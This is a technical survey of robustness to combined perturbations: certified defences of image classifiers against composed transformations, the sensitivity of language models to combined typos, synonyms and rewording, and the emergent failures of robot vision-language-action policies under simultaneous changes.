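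The rule requires one classifier, one measure of distance, and a bound b that holds for the picture after the first change. A watermark meets the last condition because it adds the same values to any picture. Blur might not, because how far it moves a picture depends on how much detail the picture has. Rotation angles and blur radii are not pixel distances, so they cannot be added together or compared with r.

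Converting image transformations to pixel distances rarely helps, because the distances are too large. Even raising every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by 0.4 moves the picture by 155, while smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies can certify a distance of at most 1.9. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, point out that a large enough ball might contain all the transformed pictures, but it would ignore the constraints that define the transformation. The proof would then have to cover a vast number of irrelevant pictures and would usually fail.

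### Randomising the transformations themselves

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021), short for transformation-specific smoothing, measures distance in a transformation's settings instead of in pixels. To certify blur, it blurs each copy of an image by a random amount and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. This works directly for transformations the paper calls resolvable, where applying the transformation twice is equivalent to applying it once with another setting. Gaussian blur is resolvable because the squared radii add, so blurs with squared radii of 4 and 5 combine into one with a squared radius of 9. An attacker's blur therefore only shifts the distribution of random blurs, much as changing an image's pixels shifts the distribution of its noisy copies.

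For a combination, TSS draws the settings of all the transformations at random together. In the simplest case the settings add and the random draws are independent and Gaussian. Changes of α₁ and α₂ are then safe if

√((α₁/σ₁)² + (α₂/σ₂)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

With p = 90%, the right-hand side is 1.28. A horizontal or vertical shift of one standard deviation passes on its own, but the two together give 1.41 and fail. Shifts of 0.9 standard deviations in each direction give 1.27 together and pass. Both single certificates come from the same vote, so an auditor who knows p can work out which combinations are certified without running the model again.

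Contrast makes the calculation harder because changing it rescales the effect of the random brightness shifts. Li and colleagues correct for this and derive a condition for blur, translation, brightness and contrast combined. With their noise settings for ImageNet, certifying each transformation on its own requires 93% of the votes for a squared blur radius of 10, 82% for multiplying the contrast by 0.8, and 69% for either a brightness change of 0.2 or a shift of 10 pixels. Certifying all four together requires about 99.5%.

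### Rotation followed by a brightness change

Rotation is not resolvable. Turning a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30° once, because each turn estimates new pixel values from neighbouring ones. TSS handles this interpolation error by testing many angles and bounding how much the picture can change between them. To certify rotations of up to 30° with brightness changes of up to b, it proceeds as follows:

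1. Choose closely spaced angles from −30° to 30° and rotate the picture to each one.
2. At each angle, classify many copies with random pixel noise (standard deviation σ) and a random brightness shift (standard deviation σ_b). The correct class must win every vote. Calculate the certified distance σΦ⁻¹(p) at each angle and call the smallest one R.
3. Find an upper bound, M, on the pixel distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest chosen angle. This uses a finer grid of angles and a limit on how fast the distance can change between grid points. It doesn't involve the classifier.
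4. Issue the certificate if R > √(M² + (σb/σ_b)²).

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used σ = 0.5, σ_b = 0.2 and b = 0.2, so the brightness term σb/σ_b is 0.5. Suppose the lowest vote share at any angle is 90%, so R = 0.64. The certificate holds if M is 0.3, because the right-hand side is then 0.58. If M is 0.5, the right-hand side rises to 0.71 and the proof fails, even though rotation alone and brightness alone would each need only 0.5. Testing more angles would reduce M and might make the proof succeed, but it would also require more classification.

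The method can also allow for an arbitrary pixel perturbation of size s after the other two changes. The rule for adding distances applies again, so M becomes M + s.

### Certified accuracy for single and combined transformations

The table gives the ImageNet results for TSS as percentages of 500 test pictures. "Attacked" is the lowest accuracy under any attack Li and colleagues tried. Blur is measured in squared radius and noise in Euclidean distance.

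| Transformations and ranges | Unmodified | Attacked | Certified | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur up to 36 | 59.2 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 46 |
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 73.0 | 69.2 | 50.0 | 162 |
| Brightness ±40% | 72.2 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 45 |
| Contrast ±40%, brightness ±40% | 72.2 | 68.4 | 61.4 | 326 |
| Blur up to 10, translation up to 10 pixels, contrast ±20%, brightness ±20% | 61.6 | 47.4 | 32.8 | 238 |
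| Rotation ±30° | 46.2 | 37.8 | 30.4 | 2,358 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 45.8 | 36.8 | 26.8 | 2,476 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, noise up to 0.05 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 26.6 | 3,464 |
| Scaling ±30% | 50.8 | 36.4 | 26.4 | 1,201 |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 50.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 | 1,402 |

When the ranges match, adding a transformation lowered certified accuracy only slightly. Certified accuracy was 63.6% for contrast changes of ±40% alone and 61.4% with brightness changes of ±40% added. Adding brightness changes to rotation lowered it from 30.4% to 26.8%. However, each row uses its own random settings for the vote, and often its own trained network, so the 70.0% for brightness and 50.0% for translation do not show that any one classifier has both guarantees.

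The attacks also show that testing only one perturbation type can be misleading. Under scaling alone, an undefended network was more accurate (49.8%) than the smoothed one (36.4%). Under combined scaling and brightness changes, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 8.8%, while the smoothed network's stayed at 36.0%. A separate brightness test would have given some warning, since brightness changes of ±40% alone reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 18.4%.

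In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) aimed to certify any composition of resolvable transformations without deriving a new formula for each one. Their method calculates numerically how fast the vote for the correct class can fall as the transformation settings change, then adds up the possible fall along a path from the original picture to the altered one. Errors in this calculation add to the usual sampling risk. The results below are also for 500 ImageNet pictures.

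| Transformations and ranges | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 0.69 |
| Contrast × 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.68 |
| Blur 1 to 4 | 0.59 |
| Translation ±56 pixels | 0.49 |
| Contrast × 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 0.62 |
| Brightness ±0.2, translation ±56 pixels | 0.46 |
| Contrast × 0.8 to 1.2, translation ±25 pixels | 0.09 |
| Contrast × 0.8 to 1.2, brightness ±0.2, translation ±15 pixels | 0.06 |
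| Translation ±3 pixels, blur 1 to 3, brightness ±0.1, contrast × 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.20 |

The 0.20 in the last row is far below every single-transformation result, even though all four ranges are narrower than in the single rows, which should make certification easier. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the method and its noise settings, rather than from an inherent difficulty in certifying the four transformations together. TSS reached 32.8% on the same four, with wider ranges for translation, brightness and contrast, although the two papers may measure blur differently.

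### A fragile model or a loose proof?

Low certified accuracy can mean that the model fails on some of the allowed pictures, or that the proof does not cover some pictures the model handles correctly. Attacks help separate the two, because true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For the four-way combination in TSS, attacks lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 47.4%, so at least 14.2 points of the loss are real failures. The remaining 14.6 points, down to the certified 32.8%, could be failures the attacks missed or correct answers the proof could not cover.

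For translation, the certification method can limit the guarantee however good the model is. When Li and colleagues randomised shifts with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the classifier got 70.0% of unmodified pictures right, but certified accuracy for shifts of up to 100 pixels was zero. Even a perfect classifier would have scored zero, because 100 pixels is five standard deviations and testing 100,000 randomly shifted copies of a picture can certify at most 3.8. With a standard deviation of 40 pixels, certified accuracy for the same shifts was 55.4%.

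More noise lets the proof cover larger changes but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. In the rotation experiment, certified accuracy rose from 9.8% to 30.4% when the noise level doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, then fell to 20.0% when it doubled again. At the highest level, the classifier labeled only 32.2% of unmodified pictures correctly, so certified accuracy could not have exceeded that figure. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), smoothed classifiers often perform poorly because the underlying network is not robust to the added noise. Training that network on noisy pictures helps.

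The very low results for contrast with translation in *General Lipschitz* come from both the network and the certification method. Korzh and colleagues report that the combined randomness often left the correct class with less than half of the vote, so the network struggled with the altered copies. Their method also does not certify any class with less than half of the vote, although a smaller share can win when there are 1,000 classes. They therefore regard these figures as underestimates.

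### Newer methods and the cost of joint proofs

Some transformations, such as zoom blur, have no convenient formula. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to approximate the transformation and adds random noise inside that network, which makes the approximation resolvable. The proof applies to the approximation, so it holds for the real transformation only if the approximation error is small enough. In principle the second network could learn a combination of transformations, but the certificate would still depend on how closely it approximated that combination.

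Safety-critical uses such as aircraft landing may call for proofs without sampling error. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, calculate two straight lines for each pixel, one below and one above the values it can take as the rotation angle varies. A verifier checks every picture that fits between these lines. If the lines are far apart, they include many pictures that no rotation could produce, and the proof is loose. Splitting the range of angles into smaller intervals tightens the proof. The researchers redesigned the calculation for graphics processors, making it up to 526 times faster than an earlier method.

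They note that compositions fit the same mathematical framework but do not work them out. The amount of computation is probably an obstacle, since splitting one range into 20 intervals gives 20 cases to verify, while splitting three ranges into 20 intervals each gives 8,000. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) addresses compositions directly, for scenes in which several transformations affect several objects at once.

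Durand and colleagues treat a camera's movement as a single transformation. When a camera photographs a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, one formula describes how the picture changes as the camera turns and moves in any direction. A proof could use this formula to cover turning and moving together. Their calculation was up to 89% faster than an earlier method, and its bounds were up to 7% tighter, but the case they derive in most detail varies only one angle.

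Niazi and colleagues find the 500 pictures in a dataset most similar to the one being certified, measure how these vary, and add random noise mainly in those directions, so they don't need to list transformations. The certificate covers an ellipsoid around the picture, including combinations of the directions. At a noise level of 0.5, certified accuracy for recognising smiles was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The comparison is biased towards the new method, because the same nominal level probably adds much less noise in total when the noise follows the variation between similar pictures. The ellipsoid's axes are not labelled as rotation or brightness, so an auditor could not tell from the result whether it covers a 10° rotation combined with a 20% brightness change.

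For smoothing, transformations that need a grid take the most computation. Adding brightness to rotation raised the time per picture in TSS by only 5%, because the random copies already cover brightness. But at about 58 minutes per picture, certifying 500 pictures against rotation, brightness and noise would take 20 days on one graphics processor. Combining rotation with scaling would need a grid over both. Li and colleagues used 556 angles for rotation on CIFAR-10, and the same number of scaling factors would make 309,136 combinations. They say their theory could cover all six of their transformations together, but warn that the number of samples would grow sharply and that people may no longer recognise the pictures.

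## Typos, synonyms, rewording and translation combined in text

Edits to text are discrete, whereas an image can be rotated by any angle, however small. A short text therefore has a finite number of variants under a given set of edits, and researchers can sometimes test all of them, including every combination. But it is more common with text than with images for one change to erase another, or for a series of small changes to alter the meaning.

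### Edits tested one at a time

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) follow the usual practice of testing each type of edit separately. They tested seven types of character edit and seven types of word edit on five tasks, including question classification, sentiment analysis and question answering. BERT, one of the four language models they tested, scored 90.4 on unmodified inputs in question classification. One random character edit lowered this to between 76.1 and 78.8, depending on the type, and a common misspelling lowered it to 58.4.

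They also repeated the same type of edit in a text. Averaged over the character edits, BERT's loss on this task grew from 15.8 points with one edit to 18.3 with up to four. If each of four edits had added as much loss as the first, the total would have been 63 points. Some short questions may have received fewer than four edits. Repeating one type of edit only makes that perturbation more severe, so it does not show what a typo and a synonym do together.

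Newer language models are still sensitive to single edits. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorted edits into four categories and tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful edit in each category, averaged over the question sets.

| Model | Typos and other word edits | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
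|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues also found that adding more edits of a particular type, such as typos, lowered performance further.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) is a software catalogue of 68 edits. Each call applies one edit, but users can combine edits by passing the output of one call to the next. The order can change the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld".

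Tran reports average accuracy changes on 1,172 science questions for four single edits, but none for chains:

- realistic typos: −2.30 points
- stretched words, such as "sooo": −1.88 points
- confusable words, such as "off" for "of": −0.85 points
- doubled spaces: −0.34 points.

These averages don't show how many individual answers changed. Confusable words changed about fifty answers in each model but barely altered accuracy, because some answers became wrong while others became right. A small average loss therefore doesn't show that an edit has no effect on a model, and it is a poor reason to assume that the edit will be harmless when combined with others.

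### Counting the variants under a combined rule

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduces a language for describing combined edits. A tester lists rules, each with a pattern to match and a set of permitted replacements, and sets how many times an attacker may use each one. For example, "up to two character swaps and up to two synonym substitutions" describes every text an attacker can produce by using each rule at most twice, in different places.

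Suppose a review reads "nice film". Synonym substitution can replace "nice" with "pleasant" or "enjoyable" and "film" with "movie", and a swap can exchange neighbouring letters within a word.

| Rules used | Number of variants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | nice film |
| Swaps only | 17 | ncie flim |
| Synonyms only | 5 | pleasant movie |
| Both | 12 | pleasant flim |

The combined rule allows 35 texts. Testing each rule exhaustively on its own would cover 23 of them and miss the 12 that contain both a swap and a synonym. The number of allowed texts grows quickly with length. A text of 300 characters has more than 20 billion variants with up to four deleted characters and one neighbouring-key error.

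The edits cannot overlap, so the set excludes "plaesant film", which would change the same word twice. The set is therefore smaller than a full composition, which would allow substituting a synonym and then misspelling it.

When the set of variants is small enough, researchers can run the model on all of them. Zhang and colleagues define "exhaustive accuracy" as the share of texts that the model classifies correctly in every variant. This equals the true robust accuracy, whereas an attack may miss failures. When they allowed one swap and one neighbouring-key error, one sentiment classifier's accuracy was 36.5% under the HotFlip attack, but its exhaustive accuracy was 23.0%.

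Another classifier, which took whole words as input and had no robustness training, correctly classified 82.4% of unmodified film reviews. When each rule could be applied up to twice, its exhaustive accuracy (the share of reviews it classified correctly under every allowed combination of changes) was 64.4% for synonyms and deleted common words, 47.9% for synonyms and duplicated words, and 42.4% for all three types of change.

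### What the pairs reveal about single rules

Neither this paper nor its successor, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021), reports accuracy under each rule alone for the same classifiers and reviews. But accuracy under one rule is at least as high as under any pair that includes it, because either rule in a pair may go unused.

The later paper's ordinary classifier had these exhaustive accuracies:

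| Rules, each used up to twice | Exhaustive accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.6 |
| Deleted common words and synonyms | 68.9 |
| Deleted common words and duplicated words | 65.2 |
| Duplicated words and synonyms | 55.1 |

Accuracy must therefore be at least 68.9% under synonyms alone and 65.2% under duplication alone. Using both lowers it to 55.1%, at least ten points lower than under either rule alone. This need not involve any emergent failures. Synonyms alone could lower accuracy by up to 15.7 points and duplication alone by up to 19.4, which could together account for the whole loss of 29.5 points if the two rules affected mostly different reviews.

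### Certificates for combined edits

The 2021 paper also proves robustness to combined edits without listing every variant. Its method works for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers called its internal state.

At each position in the text, the program tracks how many times it has used each rule. With two rules and up to two uses of each, there are nine pairs of counts. For each pair, the program stores a range for every number in the network's state, wide enough to include all the variants with those counts. It then works out how the ranges change when the next word stays the same or is edited. If every state within the final ranges gives the correct answer, the certificate covers all the combinations.

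The ranges can include states that no variant produces. If a number falls between 1 and 2 for some variants and between 10 and 12 for others, the program stores the range from 1 to 12. The extra states can make the proof fail even when the model is right on every variant.

Training with these ranges makes proofs much easier. For duplicated words and synonyms, it raised certified accuracy from 0.5% to 55.4% and exhaustive accuracy from 55.1% to 64.0%, while accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 84.6% to 80.2%. Zhang and colleagues then varied how often the opponent could use each rule against the trained classifier:

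| Uses allowed per rule | Certified | Exhaustive | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 61.9 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 45.0 | not computed | 67.9 |
| 5 | 41.7 | not computed | 67.6 |

With five uses of each rule, a review could have about ten billion variants, too many to test individually. Certifying the whole test set took less than four minutes on average. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widens as the number of edits grows, so the true accuracy becomes less certain.

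*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) also covers combinations, by limiting the total number of character edits. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. As with pixel distances, separate changes add up, so a certificate for distance 2 covers one insertion plus one deletion. That certificate would rarely cover a synonym, since changing "film" to "movie" takes several character edits.

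None of these methods easily extends to paraphrase or translation because, unlike a word's allowed synonyms, the acceptable ways to reword or translate a paragraph cannot all be listed.

### Second-language phrasing combined with typos

In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested recent language models on two changes to prompts, separately and together. One program rewrote prompts to resemble the English of second-language learners, for example by leaving out articles and changing the word order, with eight settings based on different first languages. Another program added typos at a low, moderate or severe rate. For the combined condition, they added typos to the rewritten prompts.

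The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with severe typos. The results with rewriting are averages over the eight settings. The last column shows what accuracy would have been if the losses from rewriting and typos had added up.

| Model | Unmodified | Rewriting alone | Typos alone | Both | Both, if losses add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 77.2 | 91.0 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
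| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 75.4 | 88.9 | 67.3 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 65.7 | 68.1 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 40.8 | 38.7 |

Every model did worse with both changes than with either alone, but adding the separate losses predicted the combined accuracy to within about two points. An auditor who had tested each change separately could have forecast these averages well, but not which problems the models would get wrong.

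Whether the two changes appear to interact depends on how the expected combined effect is calculated. For robots, Fei and colleagues multiplied success rates instead of adding losses. That method predicts 72.6% for GPT-5.2 and 51.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and all four models scored 2.4 to 4.0 points below its predictions. This shortfall indicates a harmful interaction if success rates should multiply, but the same results show almost no interaction if losses should add.

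Other tasks gave more varied results. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three models' combined losses were close to the sum of their separate losses, but Llama-3-8B lost about 11 points less than that sum. Liu and colleagues warn that a model that has already lost most of its accuracy has less left to lose. In AlpacaFarm, where an automated judge compares each response with a reference, Llama-3-8B's score fell by 9.6 points with rewriting, 11.5 with severe typos and 24.4 with both, slightly more than the sum.

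The evidence is weaker for MT-Bench, which tests conversations. On its 0-to-5 scale, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost about 0.15 points more under combined perturbations than the sum of its losses under each one alone, while Qwen2.5-7B lost about 0.12 less. But the automated judge's scores differed from human ratings by 0.90 on average and had a rank correlation with them of only 0.44. Differences as small as 0.15 and 0.12 could come from the judge scoring altered conversations differently, rather than from the models' answers.

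### The missing comparison with translation

Prompts that imitate second-language phrasing are still in English, so they do not test translation. To measure how rewording and translation interact, researchers would need to test four versions of each question: the original, a reworded version, a translation and a reworded translation. Liu and colleagues did not translate their prompts, and the four categories of edit in *Brittlebench* do not include translation.

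In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) tested ten types of typo and word edit separately on Polish texts, editing the words that mattered most to a smaller model. In cyberbullying detection with Mistral 7B, keyboard errors turned 34.8% of correct answers into wrong ones, while missing accents turned 1.3%. Running the same tests on English versions of the texts would show whether typos do more harm in Polish.

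Prompt format and wording need the same comparison. The *Brittlebench* table gives separate losses for extra characters and for paraphrase, but these do not show how a model handles a paraphrased question with extra characters around it.

### When one rewrite erases another

Suppose a tester adds a typo to a Polish question and then translates it into English. If the typo produces a meaningless string, a good translator will probably recognise the intended word and write correct English. The English question then contains no typo, so a correct answer shows only that the model can handle the translation.

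A typo can also produce another real word. Chrabąszcz and colleagues give the example of "kąt" ("angle"), which becomes "kat" ("executioner") without its accent. A translator who takes this literally will write "executioner", a serious error that no longer looks like a typo in the English text. If the tester translates first and adds the typo afterwards, neither problem arises, because the typo stays visible in the final text.

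Paraphrasing can also undo earlier edits. A synonym rule may change "nice" to "pleasant", and a paraphrasing model may change it back. Language models may also tidy up a text as they reword it. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) found that search questions became more predictable to language models when a language model rewrote them, and less predictable when typos were added. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing with GPT-4o may make questions easier by standardising their language.

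Paraphrasing a misspelled question could therefore produce a compensated success, which would help users only if the system always paraphrased its input.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by checking that the final text still contains each intended change. Adding typos last, as Liu and colleagues did, keeps the rewriting from removing them. Saving each rewrite and using it in both the single and combined tests also helps, because a language model may reword the same question differently each time. Tran guarantees repeatable output only for edits that do not use a language model.

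### Checking that the meaning survived

Small changes in meaning can accumulate. "Some students passed" might become "several students passed", then "many students passed", and finally "most students passed". Each sentence is close in meaning to the one before it, but the last makes a different claim from the first. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of preserving the meaning and lost meaning never returns, four rewrites preserve it about 81% of the time. Checkers should therefore compare the final text with the original, not just with the previous version.

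Published checks give very different results:

| Study | Edits | Judges | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moradi and Samwald | character edits, repeated words and verb changes | 20 people | 94% |
| Moradi and Samwald | deletions, synonyms, negation and word order | 20 people | 39% |
| Romanou and colleagues | all their edit types, one at a time | a language model, with three experts checking the riskiest edits | 99.8% |
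| Tran | word edits, one at a time | a language model | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues | second-language rewriting | members of the research team | 60.0% to 73.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | severe typos | members of the research team | 63.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | rewriting and severe typos | members of the research team | 70.8% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because the studies used different standards. Romanou and colleagues required only that the correct answer stay the same and that the question keep the information needed to answer it. Liu and colleagues required that both the overall meaning and the key information be preserved. Tran used only six source texts, so the 74% is a rough estimate.

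Typos and rewriting do not undo each other's damage to meaning, even though the combined edits in the last row seem to preserve meaning better than severe typos alone. Liu and colleagues checked the combination on 12 source prompts and each change alone on a different set of 45.

Roughly a third of the rewritten prompts lost some of their meaning or key information, so many of the mathematics problems that GPT-5.2 got wrong after rewriting may have become ambiguous or unsolvable. Those errors would not be robustness failures. Scoring only the combined prompts that human checkers had approved would separate robustness failures from errors caused by damaged prompts.

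Moradi and Samwald used this kind of filter for deletions, synonyms and negation. They checked edited texts by hand until they had 200 usable ones for each task, and corrected the label where an edit had changed the right answer. They did not filter the texts with changed word order, although they treated reordering as an edit that might alter the meaning when they questioned the 20 participants. The losses from reordering may therefore come partly from texts that no longer made sense.

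Another option is to leave the words that determine the answer unchanged. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded reading passages but left the answer itself untouched. On MMLU, replacing words lowered Mistral Large's score by 9.4 points, compared with 2.0 for changing sentence structure. Even when the answer is left untouched, a synonym elsewhere in the passage could change which answer is correct.

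The same question about the output arises with summaries, because a model can summarise an article correctly in many ways. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered articles in three ways: typos with deleted words, synonyms, and paraphrase. They compared the resulting summaries with a reference summary and with the model's own summary of the original article.

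For one model trained on news articles, paraphrasing the article lowered the summaries' word overlap with the reference by only 0.6%. Yet the new summaries differed considerably from the model's original ones, with a similarity score 0.45 below a perfect match, compared with 0.07 for typos and deletions. Measuring only word overlap with the reference would have missed most of this change. Li and colleagues also point out that lower overlap may reflect a valid rewording. Their typo condition combines typos and deletions, but without separate results for each, we can't tell whether the two interact.

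## Robots facing reworded instructions and physical changes together

Some robots also take written instructions, and they may face a reworded instruction and a moved camera or worn motor at the same time. The program that controls them is called a vision-language-action model, or policy. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put both moka pots on the stove", outputs a few small arm movements, and repeats this with new images until the task is done or time runs out.

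This loop makes the effect of combined changes hard to predict. A small error in judging distance puts the arm in the wrong place, and the next images may be unlike any in the training data. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-GAUGE* that such an early error can shift the whole path that follows. The loop also lets a robot recover, for example by retrying a missed grasp. A second change can therefore turn a small error into a failure, or happen to send the arm along a path that works.

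Most of the experiments below use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks. The tasks are split into four groups of ten, each with a different focus: object positions, object types, goals, or long sequences of steps. Each task has 50 published starting positions, and the simulator checks whether the robot reaches the goal within a time limit. Many policies succeed in over 90% of unmodified runs.

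### The same start, seven times

Sawada and Kasahara ran the most direct test of whether single-axis results hold for combinations. They tested six policies, with 0.68 million to 7.5 billion parameters, on six axes. The last column shows how far one setting can move at the highest severity if the other settings on that axis stay fixed.

| Axis | What changes | Example at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
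| Camera | position and aim of the outside camera | 28° around the scene |
| Lighting | brightness, colour and direction | four times as bright |
| Starting pose | position and angle of the robot's hand | 21 cm away |
| Sensor | noise, blur and compression in the images | image quality cut from 100 to 10 |
| Actuation | difference between commanded and actual movement | 130 milliseconds late |
| Language | paraphrase with the same meaning | a new sentence structure |

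Each setting on the five physical axes has a step size. Severity is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers of steps, and it is 2 for mild changes, 4 for moderate ones and 8 for severe ones. One step moves the camera 3.48° around the scene or 4.77° up or down. A mild change split equally between the two directions is √2 steps in each, or 4.9° around the scene and 6.7° up or down.

Mild paraphrases change the vocabulary, moderate ones also rewrite parts of the sentence, and severe ones change its overall structure. One severe paraphrase turns "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" into three steps: find it, pick it up, then place it.

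The researchers chose ten starting positions for each of the 40 tasks and gave each of these 400 cases one fixed setting on every axis. Each policy ran seven times from each start, once with each of the six changes alone and once with all six together. The combined run used the same settings as the separate runs, so a different result cannot come from a sharper camera angle or a harder starting position. Repeating this at three severities gave 8,400 runs for each policy.

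However, the combined change is larger than any of its parts. If steps on different axes count equally, five physical changes of severity 2 have a combined severity of √(5 × 2²), or about 4.5, slightly more than one moderate change. Some of the extra harm may therefore come from size alone. The severity scale isn't enough to tell whether it does, because a step in lighting may not be as harmful as a step in camera position.

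### Splitting the difference in two

Sawada and Kasahara split the difference between the simultaneous success rate and the independence prediction into two parts:

simultaneous rate − independence prediction = (conjunction − independence prediction) + (simultaneous rate − conjunction).

The first bracket reflects how far the single-axis failures overlap, and the second the effect of combining the changes. In the invented example with six starting positions, the two terms are −0.079 and −0.167, so the first accounts for about a third of the shortfall.

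Unlike in this example, the first bracket was positive at every severity for five of the six real policies, so the separate changes tended to cause failures in the same cases. Multiplying the single-axis rates therefore underestimated the share of cases that pass every separate test for these policies. For OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two largest policies, the bracket was 4.6 percentage points at mild severity.

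A positive first bracket can offset a negative second one. If the first is +5 points and the second is −5, the simultaneous rate equals the independence prediction. A tester who compared only the simultaneous rate with the prediction might conclude that the changes act independently, even though the single-axis failures overlap and combining the changes does extra harm.

### Equal totals, different failures

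The second bracket equals the rate of compensated successes (cases that fail at least one separate test but succeed in the combined run) minus the rate of emergent failures (cases that pass every separate test but fail in the combined run), so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The table gives four results as percentages of the 400 cases, and the net change and its 95% confidence interval in percentage points.

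| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | All changed outcomes | Net change | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate | 13.50 | 13.75 | 27.25 | +0.25 | −6.00 to 6.51 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.50 | 12.50 | 29.00 | −4.00 | −10.00 to 2.25 |
| π0.5, moderate | 20.25 | 13.25 | 33.50 | −7.00 | −13.50 to −0.50 |
| VLA-JEPA, moderate | 22.75 | 11.75 | 34.50 | −11.00 | −19.50 to −2.75 |

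At moderate severity, OpenVLA-OFT had 54 emergent failures and 55 compensated successes, so its simultaneous rate was almost the same as its conjunction, although 109 of the 400 cases changed outcome. VLA-JEPA had the largest share of changed outcomes, 34.5% at moderate severity, with almost twice as many emergent failures as compensated successes.

At mild severity, VLA-JEPA looks close to a success for single-axis testing. It passed all six separate tests in 88% of cases and succeeded in 87% of the combined runs. The individual cases match much less well:

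| | Combined run succeeds | Combined run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all six separate tests | 313 | 39 | 352 |
| Fails at least one separate test | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

Emergent failures made up 39 of the 52 combined failures, or 75%. An auditor who used the separate tests to find risky cases would have missed these 39 and flagged 48 others, of which 35 succeeded in the combined run. The separate tests estimated this policy's combined failure rate well but were poor at identifying which cases would fail.

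The confidence interval for the net change excluded zero in ten of the 18 results (six policies at three severities), whereas chance alone would produce about one such result. Sawada and Kasahara calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing 40 tasks at random with replacement. They kept each task's ten cases together because cases from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

A small number of changed outcomes doesn't always mean that the separate tests predict well. The smallest policy, PredVLA, mostly failed under paraphrase alone, so its failures under combined changes were easy to predict. Its success rate under simultaneous changes was at most 1.2%, and at most 1.25% of its cases changed outcome because it had so few successes to begin with. The same applies to UniVLA under severe changes, where camera changes alone reduced success to 3.8%, although success under lighting changes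 was 88.8%.

### Could the changed outcomes be chance?

Three of the policies, π0.5, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA, choose their movements partly at random, so a policy can succeed in one run and fail in the next from the same start. Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 runs for each of them with a new random seed. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75.

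The net changes were less stable. For π0.5 at moderate severity, the net change shrank from −7 points in the first runs to −3 in the repeat. For SmolVLA at the same severity, the first runs showed a gain of 5.5 points with an interval that excluded zero, but the repeat's interval included zero. Larger effects persisted in the repeat, including those for VLA-JEPA at moderate and high severity.

Individual cases may have changed by chance even if the rates are stable, because chance also produces stable rates. Suppose a policy succeeds at random in 95% of runs, whatever the perturbations. It would pass all six separate tests in 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, of cases. Emergent failures would then make up 3.7% of cases and compensated successes 25.2%, so almost 29% would change outcome without any interaction between perturbations. Repeating the test with a new seed would give nearly the same rates.

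The balance between emergent failures and compensated successes is better evidence. Chance alone would produce many more compensated successes than emergent failures, because a policy has six opportunities to fail in the separate tests and only one in the combined run. But for π0.5 at moderate severity, emergent failures were more common in both sets of runs (20.25% against 13.25% in the first and 18.50% against 15.50% in the second). Chance alone can't explain that, so combining the perturbations must have done some extra harm.

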